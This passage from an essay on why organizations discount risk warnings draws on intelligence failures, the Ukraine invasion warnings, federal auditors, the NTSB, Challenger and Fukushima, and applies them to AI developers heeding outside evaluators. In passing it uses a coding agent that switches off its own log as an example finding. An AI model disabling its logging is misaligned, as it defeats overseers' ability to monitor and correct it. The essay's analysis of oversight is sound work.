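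Hannen and colleagues favor perspective taking, deliberately looking at a problem from the other person's point of view. In their survey, the link between a negative attitude and neglect of the partner's knowledge was about 42% weaker among people who did this a lot than among people who did it little. Nobody in the survey was trained to do it, so it is unknown whether a company could teach the habit to a release committee.

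Companies can also reward employees for listening to outsiders. Huawei links its engineers' appraisals to the results of their work with outside partners, according to *Beating 'Not Invented Here' Syndrome* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. An AI developer could give engineers credit for confirming and repairing faults that outsiders report. It should avoid rewarding them simply for agreeing, because outsiders are sometimes wrong.

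### Managers who prefer outsiders

Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, argue that the opposite bias, a preference for outside knowledge, is also common. They point out that managers often take advice from consultants after ignoring the same advice from their own staff. Most of their evidence comes from interviews at two companies.

Fresh Choice, an American chain of salad-buffet restaurants, copied the food of a smaller rival, Zoopa, along with the look of its restaurants and its program for hiring friendlier staff. In 1997 Fresh Choice bought Zoopa, partly for what Fresh Choice's director of strategic planning called "intellectual capital." After the purchase, Fresh Choice's executives lost interest in Zoopa's service, concentrated on cutting its costs and spoke less well of its managers. All three Zoopa general managers who had joined Fresh Choice left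 within three months.

Xerox, by contrast, showed more interest in an outside firm's service than in its own. Its Palo Alto research center developed Documents.com, a web service for printing, summarizing and translating documents, about three years before competitors worked on anything similar. Executives called the project an "ugly baby" and had cut off its funding by 1999. When a firm named Impresse offered a similar service, Xerox sent two managers to assess it as a possible partner or purchase, and they came back impressed.

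Each case has an innocent explanation. Impresse's success was new evidence that customers wanted such a service, and the research center's chief scientist admitted that three years earlier it had not been clear that the idea was right. Fresh Choice may have learned all it could from Zoopa, or discovered weaknesses once it saw the accounts. Menon and Pfeffer chose two contrasting cases partly to deal with such objections. For example, a merger can't explain Xerox's behavior, and Xerox's interest rose over time while Fresh Choice's fell. But the two companies could still have different innocent explanations.

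They also surveyed 42 experienced managers, who rated learning from outsiders as more important to their organization's success than learning from other departments and offices (4.3 versus 3.9 out of 5). I give this result little weight, if only because the outsiders included customers, whom few managers would call unimportant.

Experiments give the idea firmer support. In *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006) found that people avoided knowledge from rivals inside their organization but sought it from rivals outside. The more threatening an outside rival seemed, the more people pursued its knowledge. People expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's knowledge, so they valued it less. The pattern weakened when people first had a chance to affirm their own worth, which suggests that a threat to their self-worth was part of the cause.

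This seems to contradict Hussinger and Wastyn, who found resistance to competitors' knowledge. Both results could be right if the German survey captured engineers' resistance and the interviews captured executives' enthusiasm. Executives who worry about losing customers have good reason to want a competitor's methods, but the engineers who must adopt those methods may take them as an insult.

### Which outsiders should get a hearing

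Menon and Pfeffer give two main reasons for preferring knowledge from outsiders. The first is status, because praising a colleague may help that colleague win the next promotion, while praising an outsider poses little threat to the manager's own standing. The second is availability. Managers can inspect a colleague's work closely and see its flaws, whereas outside knowledge seems special because it is scarce, and its flaws stay hidden longer. People who have paid a lot for knowledge may also want to believe it was worth the money.

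Applied to AI risk assessment, these reasons predict different treatment for different assessors.

| | Internal safety team | Hired evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to a product manager's status | High if the teams compete for staff, computing power or influence | Low | Low, though it may threaten the company's freedom to act |
| Scarcity | Low | High for a short visit, lower for an embedded evaluator | High, especially if it has expertise the company lacks |
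| How easily managers can find flaws in the work | Very easily | Depends on how much the evaluator shares | With difficulty if the institute keeps its methods secret |
| Predicted reception by managers | Worst | Best | Good, unless they fear regulation |

The developer's safety staff will probably react differently from its product managers. The safety staff don't compete with a hired evaluator for promotion, but the evaluator does similar work and may find something they missed. Executives could therefore welcome a report that their safety team resents. If the executives then ask the safety team to assess the report, they could reject it because of the team's resentment.

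Embedding an evaluator gives it better access, which removes a sound reason for discounting its findings, but daily contact also makes the evaluator less scarce and its mistakes easier to see. It might lose some of an outsider's appeal, as Zoopa's managers did. This is speculative, because a case involving two restaurant chains is weak evidence of how Anthropic will treat METR.

OpenAI responded faster to government testers than to some of its own employees, which loosely fits these predictions. But the testers had a working attack, which may explain the difference even if OpenAI had no preference for outsiders. The experiment with identical memos could test the predictions if it compared product managers, executives and safety staff.

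Nearly all of this research concerns ideas and technologies that a company might use, rather than warnings. Fresh Choice wanted Zoopa's methods because they seemed likely to attract more customers. A report that a coding agent switches off its log is likely to mean a delay, so it may have little of the appeal that other outside knowledge has. The reasons for rejecting outside knowledge may remain, because a warning implies that something the engineers built is faulty, which probably hurts their pride more than hearing that somebody else had a good idea. It is also harder to confirm that a warning was right. Xerox could see that Impresse had attracted investors, but a developer that heeds a warning and has no accident may never find out whether one would have happened otherwise.

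## How policymakers treat intelligence warnings and outside forecasts

Intelligence agencies warn leaders who often have plans that would suffer if the warnings were right. Their warnings are therefore a closer comparison for AI evaluation than research on useful technologies is. An analyst estimates a danger from incomplete evidence, and someone else decides how to respond. The analyst may also have to keep the evidence secret, as METR did after Anthropic's redactions.

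Intelligence warnings are useful evidence on this question because a defense ministry gets assessments from its own staff, from other agencies of the same government and from foreign services. Some warnings also concern events that clearly either happen or don't, so people can see afterward who was right. But historians mostly study disasters, and leaders who rightly ignored a false alarm get little attention, so the famous cases can't show how often ignoring a warning is a mistake.

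### Why leaders reject warnings

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major intelligence failures happen mainly because leaders fail to use the intelligence they receive. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and he blamed their psychology more than analysts missing relevant facts. He also doubted most proposed remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always analyzing the worst case, because leaders have too little time for some and others create new problems. For example, leaders may stop listening if analysts always describe the worst case.

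A successful warning can damage the reputation of the analysts who gave it. If the attacker learns that he has lost the advantage of surprise and calls off the attack, the analysts will seem to have been wrong, and leaders may trust them less the next time.

Robert Jervis's *Why Intelligence and Policymakers Clash* (2010) attributes the conflict between policymakers and intelligence analysts to their different jobs. According to *The Limits of Intelligence*, a summary in The Wilson Quarterly, presidents of every party struggle to lead with confidence in an ambiguous world, and analysts who do their job well make this harder by pointing out what nobody knows. Jervis thought leaders become especially unreceptive to contrary evidence once they have chosen a course of action. Leaders also tend to put off expensive precautions until the warnings are overwhelming, and may meanwhile question the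 source's credibility.

Joshua Rovner's book *Fixing the Facts* (2011) adds that public commitment can lead leaders to politicize intelligence. According to Rovner (2012), relations between leaders and analysts break down in two ways: leaders neglect intelligence, or they politicize it by manipulating estimates to fit their policies. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy needs allies against its critics. An intelligence agency is an unusually persuasive ally because people assume it knows secrets, so the leader has a strong incentive to press it for support. The book's cases include Lyndon Johnson on Vietnam, Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford on the Soviet Union, and George W. Bush on Iraq, according to SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*.

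These accounts apply to warnings from insiders as well as outsiders. Most of the analysts worked for the same government as the leaders who ignored or pressured them, so the theories mainly describe motivated discounting. Rovner's theory suggests that an AI developer that has publicly called a model safe may want an evaluator's endorsement more than its findings.

### The Pentagon's own analysis before the Iraq war

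In 2002, as the Bush administration argued for confronting Iraq, the CIA knew of contacts between Saddam Hussein's government and al-Qaeda but doubted that these amounted to an alliance. Staff working for Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, reviewed the intelligence themselves and concluded that the relationship was much closer. They briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and the CIA's director in August, and White House staff in September. The White House briefing included a slide criticizing how the intelligence agencies assessed the evidence. Feith's staff had left that slide out of the CIA director's briefing, so the agency could not answer the criticism before it reached the White House.

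The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this work was lawful but "inappropriate," because Feith's staff had presented conclusions that conflicted with the intelligence agencies' consensus without making the disagreement clear. Feith replied that his staff had been criticizing intelligence, not producing it. Policymakers should question analysts, and these agencies had recently failed to stop the attacks of September 11, but Feith's staff also supplied their own answer. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda had ever become a working partnership.

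The conclusion Feith's staff wanted to reach explains their rejection of the CIA's assessment better than a dislike of outsiders does. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also doubted much of the evidence for an alliance, although Feith's staff may have regarded its analysts as a separate group. Secrecy does not explain the rejection either, because the staff had access to the underlying reports.

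The estimates of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were wrong in a different way. The agencies largely told the administration what it wanted to hear. Rovner blames policy pressure, which he thinks changed how the agencies treated their worst-case scenarios. But the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials pressed analysts to change their judgments about the weapons. Both could be right if analysts knew what their leaders wanted without being told. The analysts could also have made the mistake on their own. Weapons inspectors had left Iraq years earlier, and Rovner (2015) acknowledges in *Why U.S. intelligence is right about Iran* that the analysts had very little reliable information.

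### What the United States and Britain said about Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American and British officials began warning their allies that Russia might invade Ukraine. They soon released much of the warning to the public. On January 22, 2022, the British Foreign Office accused Moscow of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv and named a possible candidate. On February 3, American officials said that Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack as an excuse for war. On February 18, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. *La guerre d'Ukraine et le renseignement* (Ramos, 2022) describes the two governments' use of declassified information as massive.

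Outsiders could check only part of this. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian troops near the border, so hardly anyone disputed that Russia could attack. People disagreed about what Putin intended, and the best evidence on that was secret. When a reporter asked for proof of the fake video plot, the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, offered little beyond his own statement. Releasing more might have revealed to Russia how the Americans knew.

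### France

*Diplomacy at All Costs* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of French thinking, based on interviews with senior officials in the French foreign and defense ministries and the armed forces. The officials knew that Putin wanted to restore Russia's power, but they expected him to avoid a large war because he could achieve a lot without one. They worried more that he would bribe, infiltrate or economically coerce Ukraine. One foreign ministry official said they had thought a full invasion "was the worst way to go for him."

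French defense officials tested this view in several wargames with civilian experts on Russia and Ukraine. According to a high-ranking officer, all the experts thought a large-scale invasion was very unlikely and that Russia could not install a puppet government in Kyiv. They were right about the puppet government but wrongly assumed that Putin understood this too. A wargame can show that an invasion would go badly, but it is a poor way to find out whether a particular leader believes it would.

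The interviews also suggest that the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, before a war France opposed, still damaged American credibility when the Americans and British shared their assessments of Ukraine. The high-ranking officer described doubts about American motives as well as accuracy. Another interviewee said that since de Gaulle, France had wanted to assess the world's instability independently, which sounds more like a general preference for French judgment.

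The French did believe some of what the Americans told them, though. In the summer of 2021, Putin published an essay about Ukraine that made some French officials suspicious. American officials seemed fairly unconcerned in late August and early September, which reassured some of the French. One foreign ministry official recalled concluding, mistakenly, that the threat was probably not so serious. If French officials accepted American reassurance but doubted American alarm, distrust of the source can't fully explain their doubts. However, this is mostly one person's recollection, and the reassurance matched what many of his colleagues already believed.

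France acted on part of the warning. Its foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, threatened Russia with "massive strategic consequences," and French officials helped draft sanctions in case of an invasion. But France sent Ukraine no military aid before the invasion. A defense official said that aid would probably have been central if France had expected a long, large-scale war. Foreign ministry officials said that they didn't expect Ukraine to be able to resist, and that they feared sending weapons would give Putin an excuse to attack. Both of these reasons would have applied even if they had believed the warning.

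President Emmanuel Macron's diplomacy is just as hard to interpret. He met Putin in Moscow on February 7 and announced on February 20 that Putin and Biden had agreed to meet. He may have doubted that an invasion was coming, but someone who believed the warning completely might also have gone to Moscow. A foreign ministry official told Sweijs and colleagues that the effort came from a wish to find a way out, not necessarily from disbelief.

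After Russia invaded Ukraine, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, admitted that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that an invasion would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options, according to The Caravel's *French Intelligence Chief Resigns Over Failure to Predict Russian Intentions in Ukraine*. France's military intelligence service had correctly judged that Russia could invade but didn't think it intended to. The service's chief, General Éric Vidaud, lost his job after seven months. A ministry source blamed "insufficient briefings," according to The Week's *France reportedly fires military intelligence chief*, while John Keiger reported rumors that Vidaud was a scapegoat for politicians' mistakes.

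If the rumors are wrong, this case differs from the failures that interested Betts because French leaders did listen to their own analysts, who were mistaken, and gave too little weight to foreign analysts who were right.

### Germany and Ukraine

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, warned about the Russian buildup later than other Western services and seemed less sure of Putin's intentions. On February 16, eight days before the invasion of Ukraine, the German parliament's defense committee heard that Russia was ready to attack at any time but had not yet given the order. That may have been true, but it was of limited use because a government that waits for the order has almost no time left to prepare.

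Two days later, journalists at the news magazine Der Spiegel summed up the mood as a belief that the Americans and British were scaremongering while the Germans and French were looking for solutions. The BND's chief, Bruno Kahl, arrived in Kyiv for urgent talks on the evening of February 23. The invasion began the next morning. Kahl presented the trip as support for diplomacy, but its timing suggests he did not expect an attack within hours.

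Ukraine's government, which had the most to lose, was also unconvinced. "I didn't believe there would be a full-scale invasion," President Volodymyr Zelensky said on a podcast in October 2026, according to the Ukrainian news outlet NV. He argued that partners who knew an invasion was coming would have taken preventive steps and brought Putin to the negotiating table. He had told the BBC in 2023 that Britain and the United States sent signals that a full invasion was coming but turned down his requests for weapons and preventive sanctions.

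Zelensky judged the warning by what the people who gave it were doing, which is often sensible. An AI evaluator who called a model dangerous but kept using it for sensitive work would have trouble persuading anyone. Here the inference was wrong. The Americans and British could expect an invasion and still refuse to risk war with Russia, or think that most of the weapons would arrive too late. They also sent some anti-tank missiles before the invasion.

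Zelensky had given a different reason in August 2022, saying that spreading the warning would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month and caused people to flee. That explains why he stayed calm in public, but not necessarily what he privately believed. Leaders also have reasons to reshape such memories. By saying he didn't believe the warning, a president avoids the accusation that he knew and kept quiet, and by blaming his partners' inaction, he shares the responsibility with them.

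The case shows that outsiders can know better than insiders, since Washington judged the threat more accurately in February 2022 than the government in Kyiv did. Henry Kissinger, who was secretary of state when the United States failed to foresee the 1974 coup in Portugal, had questioned this possibility, asking why Washington should "know better than the government that's being overthrown," as The Wilson Quarterly recounts.

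### Separating the causes

| Who discounted the assessment | Foreign or outside source | Past errors | Evidence that could not be shown | Policy already chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon policy staff, 2002 | Weak explanation, since they also set aside the Pentagon's own analysts | Possible, after September 11 | No, they could read the reports | Strong |
| French officials, 2021–22 | Possible, given France's attachment to independent judgment | Strong, because of 2003 | Probable, mainly about Putin's intentions | Strong, in favor of diplomacy |
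| German officials, 2021–22 | Unclear | Possible, because of 2003 | Probable | Probable, in favor of diplomacy |
| Ukraine's president, 2021–22 | No clear sign | Not among the reasons he gave | Possible | Possible, to avoid panic |

The memory of Iraq in 2003 was neither necessary nor sufficient for disbelieving the warning about Ukraine. Zelensky disbelieved it without citing Iraq. Britain helped to give the warning, even though it had made much the same mistake about Iraqi weapons as the United States. But British officials had seen far more of the secret evidence behind the warning than their French and German counterparts, so better access may have outweighed the memory of Iraq.

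The past error did give France a sound reason for some doubt. Suppose a French official initially put the chance of a full invasion at 10% and considered honest American warnings as reliable as the good test in the coding-agent example (80% when the danger is real, 10% when it isn't). As in that example, a warning should raise the estimate to about 47%. Now suppose the official remembers Iraq and sees a 30% chance that the Americans have a hidden motive and would give the warning whatever the truth. The chance of hearing a warning becomes

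0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86 if an invasion is coming

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37 if it isn't

The warning is now only about 2.3 times as likely with an invasion as without one, so the official's estimate should rise to only about 21%. The official still thinks the Americans are probably honest, but suspicion of their motive has removed most of the warning's effect. Even so, a 21% chance of a major war in Europe is more than enough reason to prepare for one. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the memory of Iraq could justify doubting the warning without justifying a policy that relied on it being wrong.

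The memory of American intelligence on Iraq in 2003 should also have counted for less as the evidence changed. In early 2022 the American government was trying to prevent a war, not seeking one as it had in 2003, and anyone could see the Russian troops, whereas Iraq's weapons were supposedly hidden.

Distrust of the source is harder to separate from attachment to a policy, because in France both gave officials reason to doubt the warning. Officials who wanted diplomacy to succeed also had a respectable reason to doubt the people who said it was failing. Their response to an identical warning from France's own service would have separated the two explanations, but the service gave no such warning.

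### The intelligence community's prediction market

Past errors and political motives matter less in a case from the everyday work of American analysts. In 2010, the US intelligence community started a prediction market on its classified network. In such a market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. This one used points instead of money, and it gathered an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

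The prediction market seems to have been more accurate than the intelligence community's usual reports, although this is less certain than it first appeared. Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded analysis reports and turned them into questions for the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" rather than numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the implied probabilities. The analysts also gave their own opinions before and after reading.

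| Forecast | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 30.2 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 41.6 |
| The same, allowing for later events | 39.4 |
| Readers' own opinion before reading | 37.1 |

The market's more recent information doesn't seem to explain why it did better. The questions appeared on it 13 to 237 days after the reports came out, but it did better even when readers allowed for later events. Its lead was also smaller after longer delays, when newer information should have helped it most.

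David Mandel, a psychologist who studies intelligence analysis, objected that the readers could not have put their own opinions aside because they had just written them down. Those opinions correlated fairly strongly (0.52) with what they then thought the reports implied. Across the five readers, those whose own forecasts were more accurate also got more accurate forecasts out of the reports (a correlation of 0.98). Mandel therefore thought the study had in effect compared the market with five individual analysts. He also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's when he used squared errors, which count large misses more heavily. The market still looks somewhat better on the simpler measure in the table, so the result depends partly on which measure is used.

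Mandel's objection is persuasive, so the market's superiority over analysts remains unproved. Traders could also choose their questions and update their forecasts whenever they liked, while analysts usually work on assigned topics to deadlines set by others. Mandel recommended giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working as they normally do.

The study also showed that readers can interpret the same verbal forecast very differently. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. If AI developers and evaluators read "low risk" as loosely, they could both call a risk low while disagreeing widely about its probability.

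Readers took the reports seriously. When they changed their own forecasts, about 80% of the changes were toward what the report implied, though their accuracy didn't improve significantly overall. In 37 cases they moved the other way, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. Those readers had apparently learned something from the report's explanation of events while rejecting its conclusion, which they couldn't have done if they had been given only a number.

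The intelligence community also paid for a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, trained members of the public, put them in teams and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the classified prediction market. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes part of the 30% advantage these amateurs are sometimes said to have had over intelligence analysts to a better method of combining forecasts.

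### Why analysts didn't use it

Hardly any of this reached the people who make policy. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the two projects. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. None of them knew of a report that had used forecasts from the public competition. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's joint assessments, took over the market for a while and then returned it to the research agency that had helped start it. That agency decided that running a permanent service was not its job, and funding ended in 2020.

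| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as a lack of professional incentives | 15 of 25 |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 14 |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 12 |
| Difficulty of use | 2 |
| Distrust of methods that people could not see | 2 |

These are the interviewees' opinions about causes, and many of them had worked with forecasting projects, so they may have viewed the market more favorably than most of their colleagues did. Samotin and colleagues also counted an answer toward an obstacle if any one of the researchers thought it was related. Still, the gap between the first three obstacles and the last two is large.

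The market's forecasters were the community's own staff, so distrust of outsiders is a poor explanation for its neglect. They were outsiders only to the teams that wrote the reports, and a not-invented-here attitude toward other teams may have played some part. One interviewee said that the market threatened the status of senior people because it gave everyone's opinion equal value, and another suspected that managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. An analyst recalled thinking that the traders were bored colleagues who "did not have an actual job." He hadn't known that the forecasts were valuable, so any doubts he had about their quality were not based on their record.

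The market gave a probability without the reasoning behind it, and only two people named this kind of missing explanation as a major obstacle. But when asked what a report should say about such a forecast, most wanted to know how the method worked or who had taken part. People may not care much about the basis of a forecast until somebody expects them to use it.

There is also little sign that leaders rejected the forecasts to protect a policy, because few leaders saw them. Some interviewees thought the numbers would not have helped anyway. One said most major decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. But that difference would determine whether a leader acted if their threshold for acting was 30%.

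The simplest explanation is that nobody was responsible for using the market. Analysts gained little by citing it, and no senior official demanded it. This differs from discounting because a forecast that never reaches a decision-maker gets no weight, however much that person respects its source. Many interviewees thought one powerful supporter could have changed this, for instance by putting some of the forecasts in the president's daily briefing.

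Fifteen of the 25 also favored requiring analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. One thought this would stop people from cherry-picking evidence as a report moved up the chain of command. Others expected analysts to resent the rule or follow it only as a formality.

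## How outside safety findings fare in other industries

American intelligence analysts could ignore the prediction market because nobody required them to respond to it. Federal auditors and accident investigators are harder to ignore because they follow each recommendation for years and publish the share that recipients have carried out, usually between 70% and 90%. But these rates depend heavily on what the auditors and investigators count, and most of the recommendations are fairly routine. Managers at NASA and at the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant were much slower to act on warnings of rare disasters.

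### What federal auditors count as success

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the fiscal 2024 count found that agencies had carried out 70% of GAO's recommendations within four years, compared with between 75% and 77% in the previous four counts. GAO then extended the period to five years and reported 77% for fiscal 2025.

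Both figures describe the recommendations GAO made in fiscal 2020, so the apparent recovery reflects only the extra year agencies had to act on them. In September 2020, for example, GAO asked the federal disaster agency to update one of its guides with instructions for reporting suspected fraud. The agency released the new guide in January 2025, too late for the four-year count but in time for the five-year one. GAO says it changed the measure because problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies, but this small change to a single document took more than four years.

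GAO decides for itself whether an agency has carried out a recommendation. Its staff must verify what the agency reports, and a senior executive and GAO's quality office review each recommendation counted as carried out. GAO counts partial compliance as failure, which makes the figure somewhat conservative.

On the other hand, GAO chooses what to recommend, and it aims to make its proposals specific, feasible, cost-effective and addressed to somebody with the power to act. It also normally lets agencies comment on a draft before publication, so they can argue for something milder. These practices are sensible, but they keep some of the hardest proposals out of the acceptance rate. Suppose an auditor makes 40 easy recommendations, of which agencies accept 90%, and 10 hard ones, of which they accept 20%. The overall rate is 76%. If the auditor drops half of the hard ones, the rate rises to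 82%, though agencies are no more willing to accept recommendations than before. GAO's 80% target gives it some incentive to avoid hard recommendations, although it has missed the target every year since 2020.

An average can also hide neglect of the most important recommendations. GAO asks agency heads to give priority to some recommendations because they could save large sums or improve major decisions. Legis1 (2026) reports that NASA made no progress in a year on four of these, which concerned cybersecurity, contracting and the costs of its Moon program. More time doesn't always lead to action. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) reports that Congress and the agencies had fully addressed 72% of the proposals GAO had made since 2011 for reducing duplication and saving money, and partly addressed another 5%.

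### Four success rates from the same 187 recommendations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and operators, but it can't force anyone to adopt them. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives acceptance rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rates are probably this steady because each one covers all recommendations since the board's founding in 1967, so one bad year would barely change the figure.

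The share of safety recommendations that count as accepted depends on whether open ones are included. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) examined the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025 the board had closed 80 after judging the recipient's response acceptable, 29 after judging it unacceptable, and nine because it reconsidered or the recipient no longer existed. The other 69 were still open, and the board considered the response acceptable so far in 55 of them.

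| Way of counting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Acceptable closures, out of all 187 | 43% |
| Acceptable closures, out of the 118 closed | 68% |
| Acceptable closures, out of the 109 closed as acceptable or unacceptable | 73% |
| Acceptable closures plus acceptable progress, out of all 187 | 72% |

The latest annual figures look better still. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page, updated in August 2026, gives different counts for the same year, 67 and 9, but the rate is still nearly 90%.

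Neither rate includes refusals that the NTSB is still contesting, because those recommendations stay open. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with responses that the board considered unacceptable. The highway safety regulator accounted for 62 of the 197, although all five of the recommendations to it that were closed that year were closed as acceptable.

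NTSB staff assess each response, and the board's members approve the classification. The board's definition of an acceptable closure refers to the recipient's response indicating that the action is complete, so the classification depends partly on what the recipient reports. An unacceptable closure doesn't prove that the recipient was wrong. In 2025, for example, the board closed a recommendation as unacceptable because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused to define "aerial work" in its regulations. The FAA thought, perhaps rightly, that its existing guidance was better for safety.

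Journalists who looked at individual regulators found less compliance than the overall rates suggest. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had either been closed with the FAA's response rated unacceptable or been replaced after another crash. According to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

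Whether a recommendation is accepted seems to depend strongly on the kind of change it calls for. Roggow found that unacceptable responses were relatively common for recommendations about regulation, management or staffing, though he did not test the difference statistically. When the NTSB urgently asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people could not quickly release, the FAA did so in three days. The NTSB has six times repeated its request for a program to monitor flight data at charter and commuter operators, and in January 2025 it still considered the FAA's response unacceptable.

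NTSB recommendations can get both fast and slow responses after the same accident. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the surrounding airspace in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB issued 50 more in January 2026. WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026) reports that six months later the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the problems. She was lobbying Congress at the time, and six months is short for recommendations that usually take several years to close.

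No known study compares how often organizations act on equally serious findings from internal and external auditors, so even an accurate figure of 80% for how often they act on outside recommendations can't show whether they discount them. One episode suggests that the recipient can matter as much as the source. The NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract to use recent midair collisions in controller training. The request was inexpensive and the same for all four, but only the three companies satisfied the NTSB.

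### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers had risk estimates from both insiders and outsiders before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

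The estimates for the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, show the pattern most clearly.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's engineers at its Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

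The outsider's estimate was the most pessimistic, but those of NASA's own engineers were far closer to his than to their managers'. A dislike of outsiders can't explain why management's estimate of the risk was more than 300 times lower than that of its own staff.

Outsiders had also studied the solid rocket boosters, one of which destroyed Challenger. The government needed to know how likely an accident was because NASA planned to launch spacecraft with plutonium power supplies. In a 1983 report for the Air Force, Teledyne Energy Systems estimated that a booster would fail once in every 35 Shuttle launches, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*. Teledyne based this on the record of earlier military and NASA rockets and wrote that more optimistic estimates had "no quantitative justification at all." The Crimson put Teledyne's estimate at about ten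 times NASA's official one, which would make NASA's about 1 in 350. NASA officials defended a much lower failure rate elsewhere, so they may have used different numbers for different purposes.

A panel with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon reached a milder conclusion. Its analysts looked at 1,903 earlier launches of solid rockets and put the risk of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, while NASA's figure was 1 in 100,000. The panel raised the difference with NASA several times, but the two sides were apparently still trying to resolve it when Challenger flew. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reports that NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, defended the agency at a hearing that March. He said the panel's calculations left out better designs and the extra safety margins on rockets that carry people. NASA had tried similar estimates for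 the Apollo program, he said, but they were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study." He called 1 in 100,000 a "design objective," so NASA was defending a goal as though it were an estimate.

Silveira's objection was partly sound, and Feynman's figures roughly show how large a discount it could justify. The officer responsible for safety at the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that careful selection of parts and inspection might bring the risk to just below 1 in 100. He doubted that the technology of the time could achieve 1 in 1,000. NASA could therefore justify dividing the historical rate by four or a little more, but to reach 1 in 100,000 it had to divide the result by about another 1,000.

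Managers also relied on the Shuttle's clean record, which was weak evidence. The Shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a vehicle. If the true risk were 1 in 100 per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 79% of the time (0.99²⁴). Even at Teledyne's 1 in 35, it would happen about half the time. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters. On one, a seal had eroded to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all.

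NASA eventually became more willing to use numerical risk estimates. According to The New York Times, a NASA consultant put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 145 per mission in 1995, and NASA was willing to fly at that risk. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, report that the agency had to do some of the early studies to launch plutonium, and that the success of those studies helped show the value of probabilistic risk analysis. The Shuttle program ended with two losses in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

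Motivated discounting most likely explains the managers' figure. A risk of 1 in 100 would have been hard to reconcile with a busy launch schedule and civilian passengers, whoever had calculated it.

### Fukushima

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, published a long-term evaluation of earthquakes off the country's northeastern coast. Part of it covered tsunami earthquakes, which cause much larger waves than would be expected from their shaking. Three had struck along the Japan Trench in about 400 years, none of them known to have been off Fukushima. The Headquarters assumed the next could happen anywhere along the trench.

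Three earthquakes in 400 years is one every 133 years, so the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is

1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 20%

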